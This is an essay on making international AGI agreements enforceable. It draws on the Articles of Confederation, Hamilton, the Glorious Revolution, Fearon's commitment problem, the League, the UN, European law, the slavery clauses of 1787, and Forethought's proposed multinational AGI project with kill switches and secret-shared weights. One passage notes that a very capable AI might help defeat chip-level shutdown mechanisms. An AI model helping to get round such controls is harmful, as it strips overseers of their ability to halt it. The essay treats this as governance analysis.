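A member that has ratified a treaty can still ignore it. The American states had all ratified the Articles of Confederation, which obliged them to pay what Congress requested. Financial History (2017) puts their compliance at roughly 50 per cent in 1781 and 1782, and it got worse after the war. Max Farrand's *The Fathers of the Constitution* reports that Congress received less than $2.5 million from its requests in five years. In 1785 it asked for $3 million, four times the previous year's figure. Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787* divides the $3 million into 30 per cent for running the government, 30 per cent for foreign lenders and the rest for Americans who held war bonds.

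New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore Congress's 1785 request for money. Congress sent three of its members to plead with New Jersey, whose legislature withdrew the refusal but still paid nothing. According to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, Congress requested $3.8 million in August 1786 and received $663.

Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, find that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but withheld the money. A state had a reason to pay only if much of the benefit fell on its own territory. If each dollar paid to Congress bought defence worth two dollars to the union, shared equally among the thirteen states, a state would get back about 15 cents for every dollar it paid. Records of troop requests fit this account. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2016) finds that states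 mostly sent men when the army was protecting their own interests, not out of duty to the union.

Distrust was a separate cause. Edmund Randolph complained that every state used the "probable delinquency" of the others as its excuse (quoted in Dougherty 2009, *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*). Madison thought this fear could stop any state from complying even if compliance was "the latent disposition of all". The difference matters when choosing a remedy. A state that is willing to pay as long as others do needs proof that they are paying, but a state that would rather let others pay needs a penalty.

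Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 15*, published in December 1787, that Congress had no peaceful way to punish a state. He reasoned that a law without a punishment is only advice, and that a government can punish only through courts or armies. Courts can punish people but cannot make an unwilling state obey, so in his view a union that makes laws for states must either tolerate disobedience or go to war.

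Hamilton, in *The Federalist 16*, expected most such unions to end without a war, because states that complied would find it easier to copy those that didn't than to fight them. Congress would also struggle to tell whether a state was unable or unwilling to pay. If Congress did use force, the offending state would look for allies among its neighbours or abroad, and Hamilton thought the first war of this kind would probably end the union.

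Hamilton's remedy was to apply federal law directly to individuals. Opponents could reply that a hostile state might obstruct federal officers too, which would bring back the need for force. Hamilton answered that such obstruction would be much harder. A state legislature can defeat a law that depends on it by doing nothing and making excuses, but to stop federal officers, the state would have to resist openly, and its own judges and citizens would have to go along.

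South Carolina openly resisted in 1832, when a state convention declared the federal tariff void. No other state joined it. Congress authorised the president to use force and also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down. Hamilton had admitted that nothing would hold the union together if a quarrel divided the whole country, as slavery later did.

*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money from the states was a benefit of the system. A union that cannot compel payment cannot make its members fund a policy they oppose, and the same would be true of an AI authority. Hamilton himself saw nothing absurd in a league that relied on good faith, provided its treaty settled every detail in advance. A treaty that set a fixed cap on training runs might meet that condition, but one that set up a project to decide which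 models to build and when to release them would not.

### Self-enforcing agreements

Hamilton's remedy raises a further problem, because a government strong enough to punish its members is also strong enough to abuse them. A federal system has to stop the centre from overwhelming the members and stop the members from shirking, which *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) calls the two fundamental dilemmas of such a system. No outside power can do either for a sovereign union, so the agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party has reason to keep it without being compelled.

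The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast gave the best-known account of such an agreement in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), about England. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to the bankers who had lent to the Crown. North and Weingast describe two ways a ruler can make promises believable. One is to build a record of keeping them, which they think rarely lasts because rulers eventually run short of money. The other is to have rules that leave the ruler no room to break them.

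On their account, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 created such rules. Several conditions held them in place:

- Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king, having helped to remove two since 1649.
- The Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and it had to come back repeatedly to get it.
- Judges whom the king could not dismiss at will protected subjects from the Crown and, to some extent, from Parliament.

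Lenders responded. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from about 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s.

The main criticism is that 1688 changed less than this suggests. Gregory Clark looked at returns on land and other property from 1540 to 1800 and found no break at the revolution, which implies that private property was already fairly safe. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades afterwards and moved with its wars. The rules may still have mattered for public debt, but their effect took a long time to show.

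Scholars often explain how a political community keeps its promises by pointing to stable institutions such as courts and the separation of powers, but Levinson (2011) notes in *Parchment and Politics* that this leaves open why powerful people don't ignore or change those institutions too. In England, the Crown obeyed Parliament partly because it would need money again the next year. From 1689 the Crown also needed Parliament to keep renewing the Mutiny Act, without which it had no clear legal power to discipline a standing army in peacetime.

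Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises Sonia Mittal and Weingast's general conditions for a constitution to last. It must limit what the government can do, so that people do not fear losing power so much that they turn to violence. Its rules must be clear enough for citizens who disagree about much else to recognise a breach and act together against it. It must also be able to adapt to shocks such as new technology, so that the other conditions continue to hold. Such constitutions are unusual, since the median country experiences violent political change about once every eight years.

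*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast 2013) concludes that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. Slavery shows how the conditions for self-enforcement can fail. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast 2010) describes an informal "balance rule" under which Congress kept the number of slave states and free states equal, giving the South a veto in the Senate over any law against slavery. By 1796 each side had eight states. When Missouri's application to join as a slave state threatened the balance, Congress paired Missouri with Maine, which entered as a free state in 1820.

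The balance rule depended on the North and South growing in parallel. By 1850, when California joined as a free state without a slave state to match it, the North was well ahead in population and was gaining ground in Congress. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that the failure to extend the rule was the proximate cause of the breakdown in 1860 and 1861. According to Mittal and colleagues, a system survives only if everyone able to wreck it expects to do better by staying in it. Southern leaders decided they would not, and left before the North grew stronger still.

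### The commitment problem

The South's fear is an example of a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off.

Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 every year. The weaker country can act now, perhaps by sabotage or war, and secure 0.4 a year permanently. If it waits, its rival will pull ahead and be able to take the whole prize every year from next year. Both countries value a share of next year's prize at 0.9 times the same share today, so 0.4 a year forever is worth 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4 to the weaker country. The whole prize every year forever is worth 10.

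Suppose also that acting would destroy a tenth of the prize each year and leave the rival with 0.5 a year, which is worth 5 in total. Both countries would then prefer any deal that gave the weaker country more than 4 and the rival more than 5. But the rival cannot guarantee such a deal, because the most it can hand over before it pulls ahead is this year's whole prize, which is worth 1. It could break any promise to share the prize in later years, so the weaker country acts.

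The result changes if the weaker country keeps some leverage. Suppose it can still secure an amount *m* every year after its rival pulls ahead. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 9*m*, because the later years together count for 9. This reaches 4, the value of acting, when *m* is one third. An arrangement that permanently protected a third of the prize would therefore be enough to keep the peace, even though the weaker country could have secured 0.4 by acting.

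Slower change also helps, because the rival can pay compensation while the weaker country can still punish it if it stops paying. The table gives the minimum annual share the weaker country must be able to secure at each point for a deal to remain possible.

| Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |

If the declining side's power falls no faster than this, a peaceful deal is possible even though that side ends up with nothing. The rival must give up nearly the whole prize for five years, a loss of about 4.1 out of 10, but it would lose 5 if the two sides fought.

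A country that expects another to reach AGI first is in a similar position. Forethought describes how the first project to build AGI, after a large enough intelligence explosion, might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project could then decide for itself whether to share its power. The countries behind it would have more options if they acted before then. Forethought lists withholding chips and chip-making equipment, supplying a rival, cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. An intelligence explosion that lasted months would also leave little time for the gradual compensation in the table.

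The fit depends on how strongly a country believes the forecast. Suppose the rival pulls ahead in the coming year with probability *s*, and otherwise nothing changes. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 3.6 × (1 − *s*), which falls below 4 once *s* passes one sixth. So a country need not be sure that its rival will pull ahead, but a vague worry is not enough.

A country's choice also depends on what acting would achieve. A country that could secure only 0.1 a year is indifferent between acting and taking this year's whole prize, so a rival could buy it off. Most small states are in this position or a weaker one. China is the hard case because it has nuclear weapons and its own AI industry. An attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war, which lowers the value of acting, but nobody knows by how much.

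The gains from AGI could be so large that the winner could easily be generous, but that would not oblige it to share them. MacAskill makes a version of the first point about the United States, and he may be right. Even so, a government deciding whether to attack would have to bet on the character of whoever held power in Washington years later.

A multinational project could make this worse for countries outside it. Forethought points out that threats from other countries would be less likely to work against a consortium, because it would have more military power than a single country and could include the whole chip supply chain. That would help members, but it would leave China less time in which acting would achieve anything, so the project would need to offer China something it could not later take back.

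### The League, the United Nations and European law

The League of Nations relied on its members to punish one another. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, they all had to cut off trade at once with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. Members weakened this duty in 1921 by agreeing that each government would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. About fifty states quickly agreed that Italy had broken the League of Nations Covenant, and in November they stopped lending to it, selling it arms and buying its goods. But Austria and Hungary refused to take part, oil stayed off the list, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Mussolini as an ally against Germany, and in December their foreign ministers drew up a secret plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Newspapers published it and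 the British foreign minister resigned. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital the following May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

This is close to what Hamilton predicted. Each member bore its own costs of punishing Italy but shared the benefit with all the others. The strongest members also had the most to lose by making an enemy of Italy.

The founders of the United Nations tried to correct this by giving the Security Council armed forces. Members were to sign agreements promising troops, and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members, would direct them. The committee reported in 1947 that it could not agree on the basics. The Soviet Union wanted the five to supply equal forces, which would have limited each to what the weakest could provide, while the Western powers wanted contributions to vary with strength. Van der Merwe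 and Hadshar describe the committee as effectively defunct by 1948, and no country has ever signed one of the agreements.

The Council has since authorised its members to use force, most successfully against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The great powers agreed to that action or abstained, and Iraq was much weaker than the coalition. Hamilton had noticed that leagues rarely tried force except against their weaker members, and a leader in AI would be a strong one.

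European governments rarely considered using force against one another, and their crisis of 1965 and 1966 tested what else could hold a union together. In the summer of 1965 France withdrew its ministers from the Council of the European Economic Community. President de Gaulle objected to a Commission plan that would have given the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over it. He also objected to the majority voting that was due to begin in January 1966. The other five members could not make France return, but they stayed united and kept meeting.

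France needed the Community too. French farmers depended on the common farm policy, and in the presidential election that December their main organisation urged them not to vote for de Gaulle, who was forced into a second round. France had meanwhile kept obeying most Community rules, including a tariff cut due on 1 January 1966. It returned that month in exchange for the understanding on vital interests that gave every member an informal veto. The agreement was self-enforcing in that France would have been worse off leaving than staying, but France was able to change the terms because the other members could not do without it.

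The Community's courts established that companies could rely on its treaty and that its law overrode national laws, which neither the League nor the United Nations had managed. In 1960 a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, complained that the Netherlands had raised the duty from 3 to 8 per cent on a chemical the company imported from West Germany, although the Treaty of Rome banned such increases. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether a company could rely on the treaty, and in 1963 the Court held that it could. In 1964 the Court ruled on the case of Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power company. It rejected most of his case but held that Community law overrides national laws, including later ones.

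These rulings put Hamilton's distinction into practice without a European police force. Importers who lost money had a reason to look for breaches and report them. National judges gave the orders to comply, so a government that wanted to disobey had to defy its own courts.

The method was slow, and it depends on national courts cooperating. France's highest administrative court did not put European law above later French statutes until 1989. In October 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal, filled with government appointees, declared parts of the European treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. When Poland also refused to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, the Court of Justice fined it €1 million a day. Poland didn't pay, and the Commission deducted the money from European funds that Poland was due to receive. This worked because Poland was a net recipient of those funds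 and so depended on the Union for money, much as the English Crown had depended on Parliament.

An AI treaty could copy part of this. Rival companies have the expertise and motive to expose a competitor that trains models in secret, so the treaty could let them sue in national courts. But the US Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty obligation does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce. A later act of Congress also overrides an earlier treaty within the country, the reverse of the rule in Costa's case. Congress would therefore have to write the treaty into American law, and it could later repeal that law. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would offer even less protection.

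### Off-switches and shared weights

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI includes physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and all nine countries' leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought says the aim is to guard against the United States taking full control once the project has built AGI.

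A switch that needed a signal from abroad would address the commitment problem. If the eight allies could still shut the project down after the United States pulled ahead, they would keep the kind of leverage that made a deal possible in the example. But the American half of the data centres would be on American soil, and a government that had decided to break the treaty could send soldiers and engineers to disconnect the switch.

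A switch that works by expiry would be harder to defeat. Each chip could be built to run only while it held a recent permission signed by the founders, so cutting its connection to them would shut it down. The Mutiny Act restrained the Crown in the same way, because the army's legal basis lapsed unless Parliament renewed it. Engineers would have to build the mechanism so deep into the chip that nobody could remove it, and a very capable AI might help find a way around it. The leader could also manufacture new chips without it, though building a chip factory usually takes years.

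Giving every founder an off-switch would give each one a veto over the project. Rhode Island blocked the import duty of 1781 by refusing its consent, and any of the nine founders could likewise stop the project. Even New Zealand, whose votes would hardly count, could threaten to do so unless it got better terms. For more than a century, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do it. A hostile intelligence service could stop the project by bribing or blackmailing only one of the nine governments.

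This changes a good deal if stopping the project takes more than one founder. Suppose each founder has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wrongly trying to stop the project because of a false alarm, blackmail or an unrelated quarrel. Suppose also that if the United States seized the project, each of the eight allies would have an even chance of noticing in time and daring to respond.

| Founders needed to stop the project | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping a seizure |
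|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | over 99% |
| Two | 7% | 96% |
| Three | 1% | 86% |

On these assumptions, a two-founder rule removes most of the wrongful stops and gives up little protection. The allies would not decide independently, because the United States would put pressure on all of them at once and fear in one government might spread to the others. This dependence lowers the figures in the last column for every rule. It might be better to let any founder halt the project for a few days and require a second to extend the halt.

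Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. It mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This removes the single-member veto, since a country with 2 per cent of the chips could destroy only that share, but it also removes most of the protection. If all eight allies destroyed all their chips, the United States would still have its half, along with any model it had copied.

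The other safeguard is to encrypt the weights and give each founder a share of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable method, secret sharing, in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A more complicated curve raises the number of people needed. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the curve would be a polynomial of degree five.

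Under a simple six-of-nine rule, six allies could unlock the weights without the United States. Washington would surely notice that this bypasses the veto it would otherwise have over major decisions. One solution is to give the United States four shares and each of the eight allies one, and require nine shares to unlock the weights. The allies would then be one share short without the United States, and the United States would need at least five allies.

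No amount of computing power can recover the secret from too few shares, so even a superintelligent opponent could not break the method that way. But sharing the key protects a model much better in storage than in use. The weights are unencrypted while the project trains them, and chips normally have to decrypt them again to run them, so whoever controls the building could copy them then. Special hardware can hide the weights from a data centre's operator, but the founders would be relying on it to resist a government with physical access. A leader would also want to seize the project just when the model became useful.

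Control of the chip supply works more slowly. If allies stopped supplying the United States, it would keep the chips it had, but its stock would grow more slowly and eventually wear out. In the table of declining power, this could turn a sudden shift into a gradual one, which makes compensation possible. Allies would lose this leverage if the leader used AGI to build its own supply chain. The leverage is also less secure because Taiwan makes most of the chips, and Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan might not join an embargo against the United States, because it depends on American military protection.

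Verification means checking that members are keeping their promises, for example by inspecting data centres or tracking chips. It helps with Madison's problem of distrust, in which every member would comply if it could be sure of the others. But inspectors cannot punish anyone, and if one member has already pulled ahead, they can only report it. Verification helps with the commitment problem when it reveals a breach early enough for other countries to respond, so the useful measure of an inspection system is how long it takes to detect a secret project compared with how long the project would need to gain a decisive lead.

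Forethought also wants founders to decide by supermajority what values the AI may have, such as having no loyalty to any one country or person. If that worked, the AI might refuse to help its host break the treaty, and the leader could not then use its main source of power to do so. But a government with the weights and enough chips could retrain the model, so the other founders would need a way to tell whether it had.

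The most reliable protection may be to give every founder each new model at the same time, along with enough chips to run it, so that none gains the overwhelming lead that makes the commitment problem so severe. The drawbacks are that a thief could steal the weights from nine places instead of one, and that the United States would have to give up the advantage that might be its reason for joining.

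### Whether a convention's treaties would have teeth

MacAskill's plan for a convention at the start of the intelligence explosion has the same problem, because its treaties might be unenforceable once the United States had all the power. He offers two replies, trust in American goodwill and a guarantee written into the treaties. The guarantee is better, but it depends on safeguards like the ones above, which the United States would have to accept while it could still refuse.

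The narrower treaties that he contrasts with the League and the United Nations also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack.

| Treaty | Why members mostly comply | Where enforcement has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Companies found substitutes, and members restricted trade with outsiders | Some illegal production in China, later cut back |
| World Trade Organization | Members want access to one another's markets and can retaliate | Since 2019 the appeals body has been unable to hear cases, because the United States blocked appointments |
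| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most members feel safer if their neighbours have no bomb | North Korea left in 2003 and built one |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The weapons have limited military value for strong armies | Syria used them, and Russia vetoed measures against it |

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the most encouraging precedent, because complying became cheap and staying out became expensive. An AI treaty might make staying out expensive by restricting access to chips and markets, but making compliance cheap is harder while developers expect large profits from the models it would ban. The World Trade Organization is a closer parallel and a warning, because its strongest member, the United States, was able to disable the body that issued final rulings. None of these treaties had to restrain a member that expected to become more powerful than all the others combined.

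Another Forethought idea is closer to Hamilton's appeal to courts and citizens. MacAskill suggests that AI scientists could form a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists", whose members would stop doing research after the threshold unless the United States kept to the plan. This would let people inside the leading country punish their own government without involving foreign soldiers, but only while the government needed them. Hamilton relied on judges, juries and militiamen who could refuse to cooperate, but MacAskill's own list of dangers includes armies and police forces that no longer need people. A researchers' strike would be strongest before AI systems can do the research themselves, so the union would have to use its leverage to get the off-switches and other safeguards installed before the threshold, instead of waiting to see whether the government kept its word.

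## Side payments and disputes left unsettled

Safeguards help a party that fears the others will break a bargain, but some parties would dislike the bargain even if everyone kept it. Founders can win them over with a side payment, a benefit given in return for joining. Founders can also postpone the question that divides the parties. The Philadelphia convention did both in dealing with slavery.

### The slavery clauses of 1787

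Nearly a fifth of Americans were enslaved, most of them in the South, and the delegates had to decide whether to count them when dividing seats in the House of Representatives. South Carolina and Georgia wanted to count them in full, although enslaved people could not vote. Several northern delegates wanted to leave them out. The convention's three-fifths ratio came from a tax plan that Congress had proposed in 1783. In that dispute, southerners had wanted a low count to reduce their taxes, and northerners had wanted a high one. Madison's notes, in Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*, show delegates on each side taunting the other with the argument it had made about taxes.

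On 11 July 1787 the convention rejected the three-fifths ratio by six states to four. The next day William Davie of North Carolina said his state would never join on terms worse than three-fifths. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania had meanwhile suggested that direct taxes, such as taxes on land, should be divided among the states by the same count as seats. The slave states would then owe extra tax in return for their extra seats. The convention accepted this by six states to two, with two divided.

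The North gained little from the exchange, because Congress raised most of its revenue from import duties and levied direct taxes in only a few years before the Civil War. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Three-fifths Clause*, few people at the time understood how much the slave states would gain. Morris was an exception. On 8 August he called slavery "a nefarious institution" and said it was "idle to suppose" that the government could tax people directly across so large a country. His motion to count only free inhabitants lost ten states to one.

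The delegates also fought over the slave trade from Africa. Their first full draft barred Congress from ever banning or taxing it, and required a two-thirds vote for navigation acts. These laws favoured American ships, so New England's shipowners wanted them and southern exporters feared them. *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), a collection from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, records Morris proposing that these subjects "may form a bargain among the Northern & Southern States".

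A committee worked out the bargain, under which Congress could pass navigation acts by simple majority but could not ban the slave trade before 1800. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina asked for 1808 instead. Madison objected that twenty more years of the trade would do all the harm anyone feared from it, but the convention agreed by seven states to four, with New England voting alongside the Deep South. In September John Rutledge of South Carolina obtained a clause barring any amendment on the subject before 1808.

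The fugitive slave clause met less resistance. Pierce Butler of South Carolina first proposed that states hand over runaway slaves as they did criminals. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected to the public expense, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut saw no more reason for the public to seize a slave than a horse. Butler reworded the clause so that a person who escaped to another state did not become free and had to be returned to the owner. The convention approved it on 29 August, the day it confirmed majority rule for navigation acts, and the northern states received nothing specific in return.

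### What the three-fifths clause did

From 1793 each state had one House seat for every 33,000 people in its official count, ignoring fractions. Applying this rule to the 1790 census gives the following results.

| | Only free people counted | Three fifths of enslaved people counted (actual) | Everyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 13 | 19 | 22 |
| Maryland | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| North Carolina | 8 | 10 | 11 |
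| South Carolina | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All southern states | 34 | 48 | 54 |
| Whole House | 90 | 105 | 111 |
| Southern share | 38% | 46% | 49% |

The last column matches CSAC's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021), which reports that counting enslaved people in full would have added three seats for Virginia and one each for Maryland and the Carolinas. The clause itself added 14 seats for the South and one for New York, which still had slavery.

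The three-fifths clause also affected presidential elections, because each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress. Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 votes to 65 in 1800. Rosin (2018), in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*, attributes 13 of Jefferson's votes and two of Adams's to the clause. Without those votes, Adams would have won by 63 to 60, and many historians have concluded that Jefferson owed the presidency to slavery.

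Rosin disputes this conclusion. A convention that left enslaved people out of the count would probably also have chosen smaller districts, so Rosin recalculates the election for districts of 25,000 to 30,000 people. Jefferson wins by one vote at 28,000, ties at 29,000 and has just under a one in four chance at 30,000. He almost certainly loses at the other sizes. The clause therefore may not have decided the election, though Adams does better at most of these sizes.

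The historian Garry Wills argued that Congress would have kept slavery out of Missouri without the extra seats that the three-fifths clause gave the South, according to a summary on the website Brewminate. This is plausible because the House voted only 90 to 87 in March 1820 to let Missouri join without a ban on slavery, and the clause gave the slave states far more than three extra seats.

### Whether union was possible without these clauses

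*How the Antislavery Constitution Won the Civil War* describes two camps of scholars. The "Neo-Garrisonians", named after the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, think most of the framers meant to help slavery and succeeded. The "Neo-Lincolnians" think most of them opposed it and made limited concessions to a few proslavery delegates. Which camp is right depends largely on whether the southern threats to stay out of the Union were real.

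Some delegates believed the threats. Sherman said it was better to let the southern states import slaves than to lose those states. An essay in Liberty Matters' *The Constitutional Convention and the Peculiar Institution* (2022) likewise treats protection of slave property as a main condition for slaveholders' agreement to join. Slaveholders had watched Pennsylvania pass an emancipation law in 1780 and wanted to be sure of their claims in other states.

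Wilson doubted that South Carolina and Georgia would refuse to join if Congress could end the slave trade, because their delegates had said the states would probably end it themselves. John Dickinson of Delaware did not believe the threat either, and Rufus King of Massachusetts added that northern states could also refuse to join. Finkelman argues in *Analysis of Slavery and the Constitution* that the founders protected slavery and did little to restrict it. He also presents evidence that slavery was widespread and very profitable, which counts against the hope that it would soon disappear.

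Whether union required these concessions probably depends on the clause. Virginia's governor and the Carolinas insisted on counting enslaved people toward representation, and a union without the whole South would have been much smaller. The slave-trade clause was less clearly necessary, since nine states were enough to start the union and Georgia badly wanted help against the Creek nation. Pinckney got eight more years of the trade than the committee had offered, and Butler got his fugitive slave clause, without either having to prove that his state would otherwise leave. Northern delegates could probably have secured the union with fewer concessions.

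### From 1808 to 1861

The convention fixed a date for deciding one of these questions. Congress banned the slave trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. By then only South Carolina still allowed it. The state had reopened the trade at the end of 1803, and ships brought about 40,000 Africans to Charleston before the deadline, all during the eight years that Pinckney's motion had added. The delay barely changed the balance of power, because 40,000 people counted as 24,000 in apportioning the House, fewer than one seat represented.

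The convention set no date for deciding the future of slavery, and no institution could end it against the slave states' wishes. *Finkelman on the Proslavery Constitution and the Civil War* (Legal History Blog, 2013) reports Finkelman's point that even in 2013, the 15 states that once had slavery could have blocked an amendment to abolish it. An amendment needs approval from three quarters of the states, so 15 can block one in any union of fewer than 60. After the convention, the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 to about four million, and the South's extra seats grew with it.

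Each side had expected its position to improve with time. King warned in July 1787 that the southern states would one day outnumber the northern ones and dictate terms. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut predicted that slavery would in time "not be a speck in our Country". Both were wrong, because the North's population grew faster and cotton made slavery more profitable. People most readily postpone a dispute when each side expects to be stronger later, but then at least one side has misjudged.

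The dispute over slavery centered mainly on the western territories, because new states brought new senators. The Constitution did not make clear whether Congress could ban slavery there, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. The fugitive clause did not specify who had to capture people who escaped slavery. Congress ordered federal officers to do it in 1850, and northern states passed laws to obstruct them. South Carolina listed those laws among its reasons for leaving the Union in December 1860. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery only after the war ended.

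### Europe paid with money

The founders of the European Economic Community also had to make concessions to win consent, but they offered mostly money and access to markets. In return for opening its market to West German industry, France insisted on a common market for food. The Treaty of Rome in 1957 set general aims for farm policy and left the prices and subsidies for later. France could wait because the customs union advanced in stages, and France would not agree to the second stage without a farm deal. Ministers missed their deadline of 31 December 1961, kept negotiating as if the date had not passed, and settled two weeks later on a common fund to support farm prices. In 1964 they agreed on common grain prices, which cut the incomes of West German farmers, and the Community compensated them.

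Regional funds served the same purpose in the 1980s. Greece threatened to block the entry of Spain and Portugal, and in 1985 the other members agreed to provide 6.6 billion ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro) in grants and loans for Mediterranean regions. In 1988 governments agreed to double their regional and social funds by 1993, mostly for poorer regions whose firms would face stronger competition in the single market.

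Side payments in money had a large advantage over the three-fifths clause, which gave the slave states extra votes with which to defend slavery. Governments can change a subsidy in the next budget, and a country that receives more money does not get more votes. European farm subsidies were still hard to cut, because farmers organised to keep them and agriculture ministers sat in the Council. Farm spending took about two thirds of the Community's budget in the mid-1980s. Much of the cost fell on shoppers, who paid higher prices, and on farmers in poorer countries, who had to compete with Europe's subsidised exports.

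### People governed by bargains they did not make

Enslaved people had no delegates at Philadelphia, and colonized peoples had almost none at the 1945 San Francisco conference that drafted the UN Charter. About 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, then lived under colonial rule. India took part, but its British-run government chose the delegation. The Charter required colonial powers to develop self-government in their territories but set no deadline.

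In 1957 France made the association of its African colonies a condition of signing the Treaty of Rome. The six members opened their markets to the colonies' goods and created a development fund of about $580 million, most of it for French territories. A few African politicians sat in the French parliament and government, but no territory had its own delegation at the negotiations. The treaty also covered Algeria, where France was fighting an independence movement.

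Colonial peoples changed much of this by winning independence. Seventeen new countries joined the United Nations in 1960 alone, each with a vote in the General Assembly. But the same five powers kept the veto, because new members could not change it without those powers' consent.

### What Intelsat for AGI offers outsiders

Forethought's proposed AGI project would make side payments to countries that do not join. A country in "good standing" would have to stay below a limit of 10²⁷ operations on training runs unless the project gave permission, and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return Forethought offers it:

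- a share of 10 per cent of the project's equity
- cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and trade in AI products
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a "fair share of newly-valuable resources"

Half of the equity would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If about 185 countries qualified and the project paid out a trillion dollars in profit, each country would receive about $270 million plus about $7 per inhabitant. The total would be about $7 per Indian and $700 per Icelander. These countries would get their equity free, while members would have paid for theirs, so the offer is generous by the standards of foreign aid. But only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board, so outsiders would probably have no seat.

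Side payments to countries outside an AGI project would be less secure than Europe's were. Greek and French ministers could defend their subsidies with votes, and the other members needed their markets. Outsiders would depend on a project that could stop needing them once it had AGI. The promise to respect their sovereignty is the least secure, for the same reasons that any promise by a future dominant power is hard to believe. Chips and data centres delivered early would be worth more to outsiders than equity, because a later government could not vote to cancel them.

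### A coalition of democracies or a global body

Forethought favors giving outsiders benefits rather than votes. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, defend a coalition of democracies partly because the United States would not accept a global body. Pushing for one might result in the United States building AGI alone.

They next argue from moral diversity, the range of moral views that have some influence on decisions. They think a good future needs many moral views represented, so that some decision-makers reflect carefully and the rest can compromise with them. Moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while moving from a coalition representing hundreds of millions to the whole world increases it only about tenfold. They add that neither arrangement would represent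 future people, animals or digital minds, who make up most of the beings that matter morally.

This is a good argument against a dictatorship, but it is less useful for choosing between a coalition and a global body. It measures diversity by the number of people, on a logarithmic scale, rather than by how much their views differ, which is what matters. Nine rich allied countries probably share more assumptions than nine countries picked at random.

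MacAskill and Hadshar also estimate the risk that the project becomes an autocracy. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting this, and four must agree, the chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But under Forethought's voting rules the United States could decide ordinary questions alone, so for those the risk stays at 20 per cent. Major decisions would need the United States and at least five of its eight allies, so the risk falls to about 0.2 per cent. All these figures assume that each leader's chance of wanting autocracy is independent of the others'. A reader of the note objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own political opponents, so the same movement could win power in several countries at once.

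Their most contested evidence is a survey in which, they report, 64 per cent of people in 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31 per cent in the eight countries most likely to join a project. The figures appear to come from a 2023 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's headline figure for the 24 countries is 31 per cent, the median of national results that ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India.

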